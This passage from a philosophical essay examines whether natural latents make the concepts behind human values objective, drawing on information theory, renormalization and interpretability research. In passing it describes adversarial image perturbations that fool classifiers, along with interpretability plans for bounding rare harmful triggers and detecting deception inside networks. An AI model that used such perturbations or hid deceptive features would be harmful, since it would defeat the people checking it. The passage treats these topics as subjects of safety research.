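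The toy case from the third section, in which a distant bit copies a with 10% errors, shows how translation can fail. If Alice uses a as her latent and Bob uses the distant bit, both latents satisfy mediation and the two models make the same predictions, but the latents disagree in one case out of ten. RSMI would still select a, so the best summary for prediction at a distance may have no exact translation into another agent's terms.

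The theorem allows for small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure as information. In one of their examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then tosses it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches nearly always have the same majority. Seeing one batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the majority is close to redundant.

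A drawback of this tolerance is that a constant latent approximately passes both tests when two regions share very little information, since there is almost nothing to mediate. This happens with distant regions of a critical magnet. In the toy case, the variable *a* fails redundancy by 0.47 bits. Natural latents and relevant operators are therefore different, and the theorem about one doesn't apply to the other.

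Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that X₁ and X₂ each determine with certainty, and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorem applies when such a quantity exists, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

### How to divide up the world

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂ matters because the same data can have different natural latents when expressed in different variables. Suppose two accurate thermometers hang in the same room, the temperature and the thermometers' errors have Gaussian distributions, and the two errors have the same variance. If X₁ and X₂ are the two readings, the temperature is very nearly a natural latent. If X₁ is instead the sum of the readings and X₂ their difference, the two are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

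A defender can appeal to locality. Each thermometer occupies one place, but the sum of their readings has no location, and Wentworth models the world as a network of causes in which things interact only with their neighbours. Locality is a good reason to prefer the thermometers, though it helps less with a friendship or a debt, which has no obvious location and whose parts could be people, messages or years.

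A few variables predict how a gas will behave, but economists and historians can describe the same recession with quite different variables, and often none of these predicts the next recession. Society may have natural latents that nobody has found, or that are too large for a human mind to use. Until someone finds them, the success of low-dimensional summaries in physics is weak evidence about the variables that values concern, since most of these belong to people and societies.

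### Similar worlds or similar learners

Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that concepts converge in practice. People learn one another's languages, neural networks contain features that humans can recognize, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge in this way. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts the convergence but explains it differently.

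This view is modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast through water, but a squid, which has no backbone, solves the same problem with a different body. Learners may likewise agree because they have similar data, goals and limits. Most current AI systems learn from photographs and text that people made, about things roughly the size of people. On this view, we should expect them to agree about apples and money, and their agreement is weak evidence about a mind trained on other data.

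The essay's best evidence comes from image classifiers. These networks label ordinary photographs as people do, but an attacker can make barely noticeable changes to a picture of an apple that cause a network to classify it with high confidence as a toaster. The network's concept of an apple therefore only partly matches the human one. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image and required consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, an attack has to make changes that people understand, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes so that it looks like a dinosaur. The training images still came from the internet, so shared data alone had not been enough to produce human-like concepts. Requiring consistency across scales brought the concepts closer to human ones. This supports multi-scale methods but counts against the idea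 that any capable learner will find the same variables.

Direct comparisons between networks are also hard to interpret. Researchers at MIT reported that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes how a laboratory at the Swiss university re-examined this result and found a more complex picture. Maria Brbić, who heads the laboratory, says her group kept asking what the similarity scores meant. Some measures can show agreement where there is none. For example, if two networks each describe 100 images with 100 numbers per image, a linear formula can almost always convert one set of descriptions into the other exactly, even if all the numbers are random.

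For most practical purposes, it may be enough that AI systems converge on human concepts because they learn from human data. But the variables would then be objective only in the sense that learners with similar training share them.

### A rare fact

Two minds with the same variables available may keep different ones. Priorities matter only when a summary has too little room for everything, because which omission does the least damage depends on what one values.

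Suppose a block contains two independent bits, each with an exact copy far away. One is a fair coin. The other records whether someone is in danger of serious harm, which is true in one case in a thousand. The coin carries 1 bit of information. The fact about harm carries

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

Suppose that overlooking the danger means a loss of 10,000 units and guessing the coin wrongly means a loss of 1. Someone who doesn't know about the danger assumes that there is none.

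| Summary keeps | Bits shared with the distant copies | Average cost of what it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin | 1.000 | 10 |
| The fact about harm | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.011 | 0 |

A program that chooses the most informative one-bit summary keeps the coin, although this is the worst choice in the table for anyone who cares about the harm. A second bit may not help, because it adds only about 1% to the information, and sampling noise could easily hide so small a rise from someone who adds bits until the information levels off.

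Harm usually has many effects, but extra copies of the fact that harm occurred make no difference, because a yes-or-no fact with these odds can't supply more than 0.011 bits. Details of the harm can supply more, but even if every case left 100 bits of matching detail in both places, that would add only 0.1 bits on average, a tenth of what the coin provides.

Natural latents have no size limit, so the exact natural latent in this example contains both the coin and the fact about harm. This answers the objection if the latent must be exact, but with an error tolerance above 0.011 bits, the coin alone counts as natural.

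The example only partly supports another possible reply, that the world fixes the variables and values only choose among them. The coin and the danger are different variables whatever anyone cares about, but maximizing information doesn't separate them, because a bit that equals the coin in ordinary cases and its opposite in cases of danger also carries exactly 1 bit. And for an AI system meant to prevent harm, it isn't enough that the danger was one of the available variables.

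### Renormalizing neural networks

Some researchers hope to renormalize an AI system's neural network to find the variables that the system uses. PIBBSS, an AI safety research organization, published a roadmap for this in 2025. The roadmap distinguishes implicit renormalization, in which a network compresses its data into internal features as it trains and runs, from explicit renormalization, in which researchers coarse-grain those features into something a person can understand.

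Greenspan, Berman and colleagues develop the plan in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The overall composition appears while the image is still very noisy, and textures and edges come later, so the noise level acts as a scale. For the explicit kind, they discuss sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a larger autoencoder, a single "scientist" feature can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The researcher sets the autoencoder's size and so helps decide whether "scientist" is one variable or several.

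The method raises the same questions for networks as for magnets. Closeness could be defined by neighbouring pixels, neighbouring words or similar patterns of activity, and Greenspan and colleagues don't expect one correct scheme even for implicit renormalization. They also don't assume that networks fall into universality classes. They write that "relevance is not an absolute notion", and propose to stop coarse-graining at the scale where they measure the behaviour of interest, since going further would leave only noise. Their programme therefore relies on question-relative objectivity from the start.

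They want it to guarantee that, for given coarse features, no change in the discarded ones can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. The worst case matters for the same reason as in the example of the rare fact. If a feature equals 1 in one case in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its variance is about 250 times smaller than that of a fair coin, so a method that ranks features by variance would discard it early. If that feature could trigger harmful behaviour, a worst-case bound would reveal the danger. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove such bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

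PIBBSS leaves open whether abstract notions such as deception emerge among a network's own concepts, and whether renormalization could reliably detect them if they did. There is good reason for doubt, because deception, like money, has no obvious place in a ranking by scale. It can consist of one misleading word or of a plan that takes months, and a true statement can deceive if the speaker knows that the listener will misunderstand it.

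### Which variables the argument covers

P4 treats everything that people value as one sort of variable. P4 is most plausible for physical conditions such as the temperature of a house or the height of a flood. People can learn these quantities from many separate places, and the quantities summarize many molecular details. For such quantities, P4 is true, and C2 holds relative to a question about what different places have in common.

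Solid objects do nearly as well. A chair moves as a whole, so a few numbers describe where all of its parts are. People are a harder case. Almost any cell in a person's body reveals the same genome, which looks like an excellent natural latent, but identical twins are two people with nearly the same genome. Tracking each body through space tells them apart. The genome and the body's path are both stable and useful variables, and biology alone doesn't determine which of them matters morally. So C2 holds for each variable once someone has asked for it, but not for the choice between them.

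A promise can satisfy redundancy if both people remember it, because either memory reveals the promise. If one of them forgets, redundancy fails, but most people would say that the promise still binds. The natural latent would then be a promise that both people remember, which isn't quite what people value. As with other functional kinds, P4 is true only in the broad sense that knowing about a promise can replace knowing many details when predicting what people will do. An AI trained on human writing will probably learn the concept anyway, because people often write about promises, but that is convergence through shared data and doesn't establish C2.

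Suffering is a stronger counterexample. Someone may hide a day of severe pain so well that nobody ever finds out. Very little information about the pain reaches other people, but it is just as bad. The state of the person's brain may well settle whether there was pain, in which case suffering is objective. But the objectivity argument doesn't support this conclusion, because its test is what can be learned from distant parts of the system. P4 is therefore false for suffering in the sense the argument needs.

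The case for P4 is weakest for goodness itself. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that some people think Claude Opus 3, an earlier Anthropic model, learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If so, handing decisions to such systems would be safer. If the concept is convergent only among similar learners, it could match ours in nearly every ordinary case and still differ from ours when a powerful system optimizes for it, as the classifier's apple did. The essay leaves the question open, and one commenter guesses that "good" as humans know it isn't a natural abstraction. Human writing also mostly records what people *call* good. A system that predicts this writing needs a variable for what people would approve of, but it could predict nearly all of it without a separate variable for what they would approve of if they had all the system's information.
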